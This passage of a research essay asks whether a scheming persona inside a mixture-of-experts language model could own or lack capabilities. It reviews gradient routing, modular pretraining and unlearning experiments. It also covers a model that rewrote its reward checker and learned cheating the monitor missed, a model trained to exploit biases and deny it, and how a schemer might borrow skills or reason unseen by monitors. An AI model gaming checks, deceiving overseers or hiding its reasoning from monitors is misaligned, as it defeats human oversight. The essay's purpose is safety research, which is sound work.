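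They remove an ability in three steps:

1. Add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted text, reduce or reverse learning in the original parts of those layers and let the new neurons learn normally.
3. Delete the new neurons, and train briefly on other text to repair any damage.

They first tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, about a fifth of the total, mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every unwanted story was labelled, the most robust approach was to leave them out and retrain. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than leaving out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

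A version of DEMix with one expert for forest stories and another for everything else failed this test. When any labels were missing, the second expert learned from the unlabelled forest stories, so deleting the first expert did not remove the model's knowledge of forest stories.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call absorption. Once the new neurons respond to forests, they also respond to unlabeled forest stories and improve the predictions there, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In another experiment, the researchers confined learning about the word "California" to a single number in the hidden state. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not selected those words.

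Absorption matters for isolating a character because nobody could label every passage in which the character appears. But it could also draw in things the developer wanted to keep elsewhere.

The team's larger experiment shows this second problem. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed learning on 20 words, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they were clearly used for much more than virology.

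The removal became selective only after the researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text. They then trained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. After that, loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above on web text, which correspond to perplexity increases of about 20 and 3 per cent.

### How well removal resists retraining

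If training on a few examples restores an ability, the model had probably only been hiding it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied this test to a stricter form of gradient routing. Unwanted text updated only the parameters set aside for it. On some of the remaining text, the researchers also switched those parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.

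The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. After deleting these parts, they retrained the model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it matched an ordinary model at predicting biology text. They compared it with models that had never seen certain articles, and with one that had "unlearned" biology through RMU, a method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject.

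| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps to recover it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology text, 3.7 per cent of its 3.7 billion tokens. The model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as that to relearn the subject. This is good evidence that the model lacked the knowledge and was not just failing to show it. RMU left much more of the knowledge in place.

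The separation also worked well when some labels were missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parts of the model, the remaining network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage into the remaining network fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

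The Wikipedia model needed about 5 per cent more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same quality on general text. The researchers tested only small, dense models and measured only how well these predicted text. They expect that a user could supply the missing knowledge in a prompt, because the model can still read and reason about the prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of a dense model. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module runs alongside the main network and is always updated. With four modules, a developer can set up one model in 16 ways by turning each module on or off, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes.

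The main network can also learn from such text, with a probability that Roland and colleagues set to 0.5 in their experiment on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The shared parameters therefore learned from about half of the batches on these subjects, even though the method was designed for separation. Blocking this learning completely would separate the subjects more sharply but make the model worse at them.

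GRAM's results are easiest to interpret on children's stories with labelled topics. The researchers measured how far through its training an ordinary model first predicted a topic equally well. A score of 1 means the end of training. For one configuration:

| Stories | GRAM | Separate model without the unwanted topics |
|---|---|---|
| Alien encounters, module on | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Deadlines, module off | 0.61 | 0.65 |

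With the module off, GRAM predicted stories about deadlines as well as an ordinary model that was 61 per cent of the way through its training. A model that had never seen such stories did slightly better than GRAM. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict these stories from other stories, and switching off the module removes only what it can't learn from them.

In the experiment with virology and the other three subjects, the model had 800 million parameters. After removing its ability in a subject, the researchers tried to restore it by training on about half a million tokens of text on that subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as a model that had never trained on the subject, and much better than one that had learned it and then unlearned it. The researchers expect a larger effort to recover some of the ability in either case.

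The method also worked in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the difference between having a module on and off grew with model size. Anthropic, which took part in the research, has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models. It warns that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### Cheating as the label

The methods so far separate text by subject or language. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead separated it by behavior in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by cheating.

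The dense model Qwen3-8B had to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, and return both its solution and the program that checks it. It got a reward if the solution passed the returned check, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. An automatic monitor caught only the crudest form of cheating, a check that accepts anything.

The researchers froze the original model and attached two adapters, which they call "retain" and "forget". When the monitor flagged an answer, only the forget adapter learned from it. Both adapters learned from everything else. After training, the researchers deleted the forget adapter. The original model had cheated on 4.7 per cent of the puzzles. The results of further training were:

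| Method | Cheating afterwards |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26% |
| Two adapters without gradient routing, one deleted | About 22% |
| Two adapters with gradient routing, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The penalty taught the model to cheat in a way that the monitor could not detect. With gradient routing, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of puzzles while both adapters were on, but almost stopped when the researchers removed one. Its success at the task itself still rose from 60 to 79 per cent.

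This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a removable misaligned persona. But the adapter mainly contributed a disposition. The original model could already cheat, and all of its parameters were still there at the end.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on examples of coding work, half of which contained cheating. When explicitly told to cheat, the model did so on about 30 per cent of the tasks before this training, while the version trained with gradient routing never did. The retain adapter must therefore have changed what the model does with abilities it already had. The researchers trained only one model per method and used 99 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain.

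The forget adapter's influence extended a little beyond the puzzles. On other programming tasks in the same format, it made the model write the expected answers directly into its programs, which the puzzles had not allowed. With the adapter, the model cheated on 40 per cent of attempts at these tasks, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. But in four of five variants whose prompts differed more, the adapter hardly affected cheating, and deleting it made the model 3 to 7 percentage points worse at the tasks. So the adapter had also learned something useful, and the cheating depended partly on how the task looked, whereas a misaligned character would behave more consistently.

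The method can also fail completely if the model starts to cheat on every attempt, because the retain adapter then has no honest answers to learn from.

### Reasoning, planning and speakers

These researchers have separated sources of text, subjects, a language, sets of facts and a habit of cheating. None of them separated general reasoning or planning from the rest of a language model. Doing so would be difficult with their methods, which need both text that uses the ability and text that doesn't. Useful training text that involves no reasoning is much harder to collect than articles that aren't about biology. Gradient routing is also designed to leave general abilities in the shared part of the network, so that the model stays useful after the separated part is removed.

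The closest example to separate planning is an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a very small agent that is not a language model. The agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost. It has two experts and a gate that mixes their outputs. When the researchers had labelled an attempt as reaching the diamond or the ghost, they let only the corresponding expert learn from it. Afterwards they could make the agent seek diamonds by relying on the diamond expert, even when they had labelled only a small share of the attempts.

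Here the label was a goal, and each expert learned to navigate to its own target, so the ability to navigate was probably present twice, once for each goal. An assistant and a schemer with separate planning machinery would be organised similarly. But in a language model, both would also need language and knowledge of the world, and learning these twice would be wasteful.

None of these projects used a speaker or a character as the label either. DEMix comes closest by accident, since judges wrote the court opinions and customers wrote the reviews. But each source also has its own subjects and vocabulary, so we can't tell from its experts what labeling by speaker alone would do. EMO's pools could form around writers, since most documents have only one, but the groups the researchers describe are subjects and genres. The personality adapters in *P-Tailor* did have a character label, but they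 learned a manner of speaking rather than an ability.

*Selective modularity*, a research agenda built around gradient routing, describes the hope of creating versions of a model with different dispositions or capabilities, but doesn't report having done so. DEMix's rule and the mask in gradient routing work with any label, including one for the speaker, so a developer could mark a scheming character's lines in a dialogue as easily as articles about biology.

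## What a misaligned persona would need in order to own or lack a capability

If nobody labels a scheming persona's text during training, the persona can get separate machinery only by accident. Ordinary training would have to send its tokens through different parameters from the assistant's, and those parameters would have to learn something that the rest of the model does not. Both depend on how MoE layers work.

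### How far a persona has to move the router

If playing the schemer adds a vector p to the hidden state, the router's scores change by about Wp, just as they do when researchers steer a model. An unchosen expert j takes the place of a chosen expert i if

(Wp)ⱼ − (Wp)ᵢ > rᵢ − rⱼ

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead that expert i had before. Take a layer that runs two of its four experts per token, and a schemer signal that shifts the scores by (0, −0.2, +0.3, 0):

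| Token and persona | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token, assistant | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1 and 2 |
| First token, schemer | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 |
| Second token, assistant | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second token, schemer | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1 and 2 |

On the first token, expert 3 scores 0.3 below expert 2. The signal raises its score by 0.5 relative to expert 2's, so the router picks expert 3 instead. On the second token, expert 3 starts 2 below and gains the same 0.5, so the router's choice stays the same and only the weights change, from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.77 and 0.23. The signal therefore changes which expert is picked only when the two experts' scores were already close.

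Most current models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before it reaches the router, so Wp only approximates the shift. But the rescaling multiplies every score by the same positive number, which changes the weights but not the ranking.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that the set of chosen experts stays the same if no score moves by more than half the margin between the last chosen expert and the first unchosen one. They also note that adding the same amount to every score has no effect. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a persona could therefore influence the choice of experts through at most 127 of 2,048 dimensions. A random vector would have only about 6 per cent of its squared length in those dimensions, but a persona vector isn't random, and training could have put more or less of it there.

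It is unclear how large margins are in practice. *L2R* (2026) added slight random noise to the input of a standard router and found an overlap of 0.97 between the old and new sets of eight experts, so hardly any expert changed. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a similar test gave an overlap of only 0.65, which for sets of eight would mean that nearly two experts changed. The figures don't contradict each other, since the models and the noise differ, but they suggest that some routers often select experts by small margins. Margins may also vary with depth. In the small model that Ternovtsii and Bilak trained, early layers concentrated their probabilities on a few experts and late layers spread them almost evenly, so a given shift would swap more experts late in the network.

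Swapping one expert for another can cause more swaps in later layers. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) describes how a small change in a router score can change which expert is selected. The new expert changes the hidden state, which changes later scores. A weak persona signal could therefore grow into a different path through the experts, or it could fade if later layers have wide margins between expert scores.

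The closest measurements suggest that a model's behavior affects its routing less than subject matter does. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared requests for code and for translations with versions that led the model to refuse. On a scale where 0 means identical routing, the difference was 0.035 for one kind of task and 0.010 for the other. Switching between code and translation changed routing much more. Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure differed by 0.10, while randomly paired requests differed by about 0.23. Refusing is a much simpler change than becoming a schemer, and random pairs also differ in vocabulary, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale.

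Zhang and colleagues then changed models' behaviour using only directions with Wp = 0, and corrected some later layers to keep routing close to the original there too. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA across six MoE models rose from 41.0 to 58.6 per cent. A model can evidently become more truthful while using nearly the same experts, and could presumably become less truthful the same way.

### What owning would take

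For a persona to own a capability, four things would have to be true:

- The persona's signal is present wherever the model uses the skill, and it is strong enough to change the computation there.
- It leads to experts, or to neurons within experts, that other personas hardly use.
- In the training text, only this persona uses the skill.
- The rest of the model learns little of the same skill from other text.

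The persona signal competes with the text itself in determining which experts the router selects. A program written by a scheming persona looks like any other program, so if the code experts score far above the others on its tokens, the router will select them whichever persona is writing. A persona has the most influence on tokens where the experts' scores are close, and those may not be the tokens that use the capability.

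The condition on training text is harder to meet than it sounds, because sharing has a statistical advantage. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, work out when two jobs are better served by one expert than by two, in the simplified setting of linear regression. Let V be the error an expert makes because it has learned from a limited number of noisy examples, and let B measure how much the two jobs differ. With equally many examples of each job:

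error with separate experts = V

error with one shared expert = B + V/2

A shared expert learns from twice as many examples as a separate one, which halves the error from noise, but it has to compromise between the jobs. If the compromise adds an error B of 0.1 and a separate expert's error from noise, V, is 1, sharing gives a total error of 0.6 instead of 1. With ten times as many examples, V falls to 0.1, and separate experts have the lower error, at 0.1 compared with 0.15 for a shared one.

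Finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the assistant or the schemer does it, so B is close to zero and one shared expert is better however much text there is. The assistant then reports the flaw, while the schemer keeps quiet about it. B is large for this behavior, and separate machinery would be better with enough examples. On this reasoning, training would separate dispositions well before it separated capabilities.

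The formula identifies the arrangement that predicts better, but training may not find it, since routers often fail to choose better experts that are available. Training could therefore keep two copies of a skill if the router happened to separate the characters early on and nothing later brought them together. Each character would then own its copy, though neither would have an ability that the other lacked.

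### What lacking would take

A persona lacks a capability only if it cannot use the parameters that implement that capability and has no substitute for them. Blocking access to the parameters is easier than ruling out substitutes. To block access, the schemer's signal would have to keep the router from selecting the relevant experts on every token that needs them, even when other features of the text favor their selection.

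Substitutes are harder to rule out. Attention processes every token, and so do shared experts in the models that have them. The remaining routed experts may also be good enough. In the comparison by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, different models' solutions to the same problem had only about 60 per cent of their experts in common, so more than one set of experts can apparently process the same mathematics. A persona can also use anything already written in the conversation, so a schemer that couldn't have solved a problem can still use the assistant's earlier solution.

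*Split Personality Training* shows how much one persona can draw from another's work. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) used a version of the dense model Llama-3.3-70B that had learned to exploit invented biases and deny doing so. They added an adapter that gives the model a second, honest character, which reviews each answer after the first character finishes. The best version flagged 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a bias and passed 95.3 per cent of the clean ones. Without the adapter, the model never admitted exploiting a bias. An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B that had never learned the biases flagged 46.1 per cent.

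None of the adapter's training examples contained the biases, so its knowledge of them must have come from the shared model. In one variant, the adapter was switched off while the model processed the original answer, so the honest character had to work from the unaltered model's hidden states. It still judged 85 to 87 per cent of answers correctly. The researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several instructions, but the gap from zero is far too large for that to explain. The honest character has its own parameters and owns a habit of reporting, but the knowledge it reports belongs to the whole model.

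A low score under a persona is weak evidence that the persona lacks a capability. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, found that irrelevant details in a persona prompt could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that even telling a model it was an expert lowered its MMLU score, though shorter descriptions lowered it less. If shortening a prompt recovers part of the score, the capability behind that part was still present. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found remedies that worked only in the largest models, so it remains unclear whether smaller models lack the capability under a persona.

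Marks and colleagues give an example that is harder to classify. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is honestly ignorant as a character, but the model may still compute the right answer while playing him and suppress it because Bob wouldn't know. Alternatively, Bob's context may route the question away from the parameters that store the answer, and only in that case does Bob lack the capability. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to try to elicit the answer while the model is still playing Bob, because an answer given as Alice wouldn't show whether the model could produce it as Bob.

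A scheming persona that lacks a capability only because of routing could also regain it if the routing changed. In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied methods meant to make MoE models forget dangerous or copyrighted material. These methods often left much of the material in place and changed the routing so that the router avoided the experts that held it. When the researchers restored access to those experts, the models recovered some of the material.

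### A body of facts, a narrow skill and long-range planning

Facts look like the easiest thing for a persona to own. If the training text included a schemer's letters with 200 code names that appeared nowhere else, no other character would need them, so there would be no duplication. Researchers have proved that a construction for separate tasks is possible, and with it 250 neurons, a third of one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, could hold all the names.

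But routing also depends on the code name. In OLMoE, "Armenian" always has the same top-ranked expert in layer 7, and an unusual name may be routed just as consistently. If the assistant gets a question that contains the name, the name's tokens may reach the same neurons and retrieve the fact. The schemer would own these facts only if routing depended more on which persona is speaking than on the name. The assistant would also stop lacking a fact as soon as someone stated it in the conversation.

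One narrow skill is writing ordinary-looking paragraphs in which the first letters of the sentences spell a hidden word. The text gives the router little information, so the persona's signal matters more. If only the schemer writes this way in the training text, the model might learn to track the next letter in neurons that are rarely active for other personas. Grammar, spelling and word choice would still come from shared parts. Poets write acrostics too, so the condition on duplication is only partly met. An assistant without the schemer's neurons could also list the letters first and then write a sentence for each, which is slower and more visible but gives the same result. A persona can therefore partly own a narrow skill, but other personas are more likely to perform it clumsily than to be unable to perform it.

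Long-range planning meets almost none of the conditions for a persona to own it. Detectives, generals, chess players and project managers all plan in much the same way in the training text, so training should favor learning it once for all of them. A plan of 2,000 tokens involves 768,000 expert selections in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the schemer's signal would have to redirect the important ones throughout. Even steering a model toward a topic takes many layers to work well. When Athmaram and colleagues steered only the few experts that a topic's Chinese and English words had in common, the topic's words became 2 to 4 times as likely, compared with 17 to 28 times when they steered all the middle layers. Planning presumably needs at least as much of the network.

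An argument on the other side comes from Wang, Gong and colleagues, who construct a three-step calculation in which sharing an expert lowers the average error per step from 1 to 0.83 but raises the error of the final result from 6 to 9. The shared expert uses the same estimate at all three steps, and these estimates cancel out when the steps are combined, so the final result is always 0 when it should be 3, a squared error of 9. If long plans work like this, separate planners could do better overall even when a shared one has a lower average error per step. Initial training rewards predicting the next token, so it would tend to favour the shared planner, while training on the outcome of whole tasks would be more likely to favour separate ones. However, the example is built to show that the reversal can happen, and in the team's experiments with trained transformers, the effect on final answers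 was too small to distinguish from chance.

A complete lack of planning is just as unlikely, because every persona can use a plan written down as text. A partial lack could matter more, because a schemer could have every ability the assistant has and still be much worse at long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An assistant that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts. A schemer with slightly worse routing that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 37 per cent. Rerouting experiments have mostly changed accuracy by a few percentage points, which is enough to produce such a gap if the model can't notice and correct its mistakes.

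### Two personas and two sets of experts

To separate owning from sharing, researchers could look for the experts that contribute most to a skill under each persona, then switch off one set at a time and test both personas. Suppose that the intact model finds 80 per cent of the errors planted in a set of programs, whichever character it plays. These invented results, in per cent, would show that each character owns its own copy of the skill:

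| Experts switched off | Errors found as the schemer | Errors found as the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The schemer's set | 35 | 78 |
| The assistant's set | 77 | 36 |

Switching off the schemer's set lowers the schemer's score by 45 points and the assistant's by 2, a difference of 43. If the characters shared the skill, both scores might fall to about 38, and the difference would be close to zero.

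The bottom row helps rule out another explanation, which is that a character created only by a prompt may be fragile, so any damage to the model hurts it more than the assistant. In that case, the schemer would fall to about 35 in both rows while the assistant stayed near 78, and the top row alone would look exactly like ownership. The researchers would also have to check that the model was still playing the schemer after the ablation. If it had gone back to being the assistant, the score in the schemer's column would actually be the assistant's.

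Routing records can't replace this test. Wang, Gong and colleagues construct a model that answers correctly and always picks the expert with the right label, yet its output stays the same when they force it to use a different expert. The label therefore doesn't show which expert does the computation. The sets of experts tested also have to span several layers, since a skill may depend on a sequence of experts, none of which performs it alone.

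### Why characters probably share their abilities

Nearly half of the active parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B are the same for every token, and the experts that vary serve many unrelated purposes. Published accounts of personas also suggest that they share machinery. Marks and colleagues write that a model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters. They argue that training tends to adapt existing mechanisms because that is simpler than building new ones. In a study they cite, fewer than 1 per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model. They offer their "persona submodules" only as a mental picture, and don't suggest that each character has its own module.

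This evidence does not show that two characters share machinery in an MoE model, because different experts can produce the same features in each character's hidden states. Marks and colleagues also caution that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how many features are reused.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, provide more direct evidence of shared parts. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, then had each model fill in a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. The share of GPT-4o's answers that used the most extreme ratings rose from 19 per cent before this training to 73 per cent after it, compared with 48 per cent after training on secure code. All four models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character.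 If each character had its own machinery, training the assistant to write insecure code should have left most of the others unchanged. However, the assistant played all these characters on request, so the training may have made it worse at playing roles without affecting characters that arise in other ways.

Costa and Vicente call the common machinery a "persona model". After it was damaged, none of the four models had a statistically detectable loss on MMLU when given no role to play. A small loss is possible, since the test had only 228 questions and two models scored about 2 points lower. The result suggests that a model keeps characters apart using machinery at least partly distinct from what it uses to answer exam questions. In Qwen3-235B, an MoE model, the hidden states for 1,000 different characters also varied along fewer dimensions after the insecure training, but Costa and Vicente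 did not record which experts ran.

### How one character could end up with its own

Developers can create separation on purpose, as EMO and gradient routing do for subjects and behaviours. This takes little extra machinery. The router that Heo and colleagues trained to assign adapters to different kinds of help-seeker has only 15,881 parameters. Separation could also arise unintentionally when developers fine-tune only a few experts to save computation, because everything the model learns about its new character must then be stored in those experts. Islam and colleagues trained their models this way, and found that single neurons in MoE experts distinguished requested styles, such as formal and casual, better than single neurons in dense models with about as many active parameters.

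A more worrying accident could happen in reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that small models gain new abilities when fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles, and they expect that much longer later training could teach more new skills. For example, a model might spend a long training run in a simulated market, always acting as a ruthless trader. If the run taught a trick that appears in no other text, only the trader persona would have used the skill, and nothing would duplicate it. If the trader's context also favoured certain experts, as a trigger did in OLMoE, all the conditions for ownership would be met.

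Even then, the skill might come from the market simulation and not the trader. Putting the assistant in the same simulation would test this. If the assistant can use the skill there too, access to it depends mostly on the setting rather than the character.

No experiment has settled whether personas share capabilities or own them separately, but the case for sharing is stronger. Every token uses some of the same parts of the model, and every character needs some of the same skills. For a persona to have a capability of its own, several independent conditions would have to hold together by chance, unless a developer arranged them. This is most likely for a narrow capability that the model learned late and in one context, and least likely for reasoning or planning.

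### What a lack would be worth

Even if a schemer persona lacked the ability to find flaws in software, the model might be no safer, because the limit would apply only while the model was playing the schemer. A model can change persona in the middle of a text. It might plan an attack as the schemer, analyse a program as the neutral assistant, and then return to the schemer, with the finished analysis still available through attention. The switch need not be deliberate, because a block of code may be enough to bring back the model's usual way of handling code.

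Lacking a capability would still make a scheming persona somewhat easier to monitor, even if it could borrow that capability from another persona. Borrowing would require a stretch of text in the other persona, whereas the schemer could use its own abilities without any visible switch. A monitor could look for such switches or read the borrowed analysis. This protection would weaken if the model did the borrowed work in hidden states without writing it down. The honest character in *Split Personality Training* could draw on more than the words of the answer, and recent models can do more of their reasoning without showing it. The protection also depends on the other persona remaining recognisable.

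Owned machinery, though, would be easier to remove. An adapter is trivial to remove. Dietz and colleagues recover the original model exactly by switching theirs off. Private experts would take more work. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, few enough to test one at a time, but in much of the network the remaining experts can compensate for a missing one, and there are far too many combinations to search. If the persona's machinery consisted of scattered neurons in experts that all personas use, we could not find it by counting how often each expert is used.

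To find the module, developers would also have to bring out the persona, because the schemer's private neurons would stay inactive in tests of the assistant. Developers could look for experts that rarely run on ordinary text, but load balancing is meant to prevent such experts. In OLMoE, the expert behind the triggered behaviour was also already receiving inputs with the trigger before the bad training.

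The effect of removing the module depends on what it holds. If it holds a skill only the schemer has, deleting it leaves a less capable schemer with the same aims. If it holds the disposition to scheme, deleting it may leave every dangerous ability in the shared parameters, where another persona could use it. With fully shared machinery, developers can't remove an ability from the schemer without also removing it from the assistant, but they can measure it by testing the assistant. With separate machinery, they could remove the ability with little loss to the assistant, but they would first have to discover that it existed.
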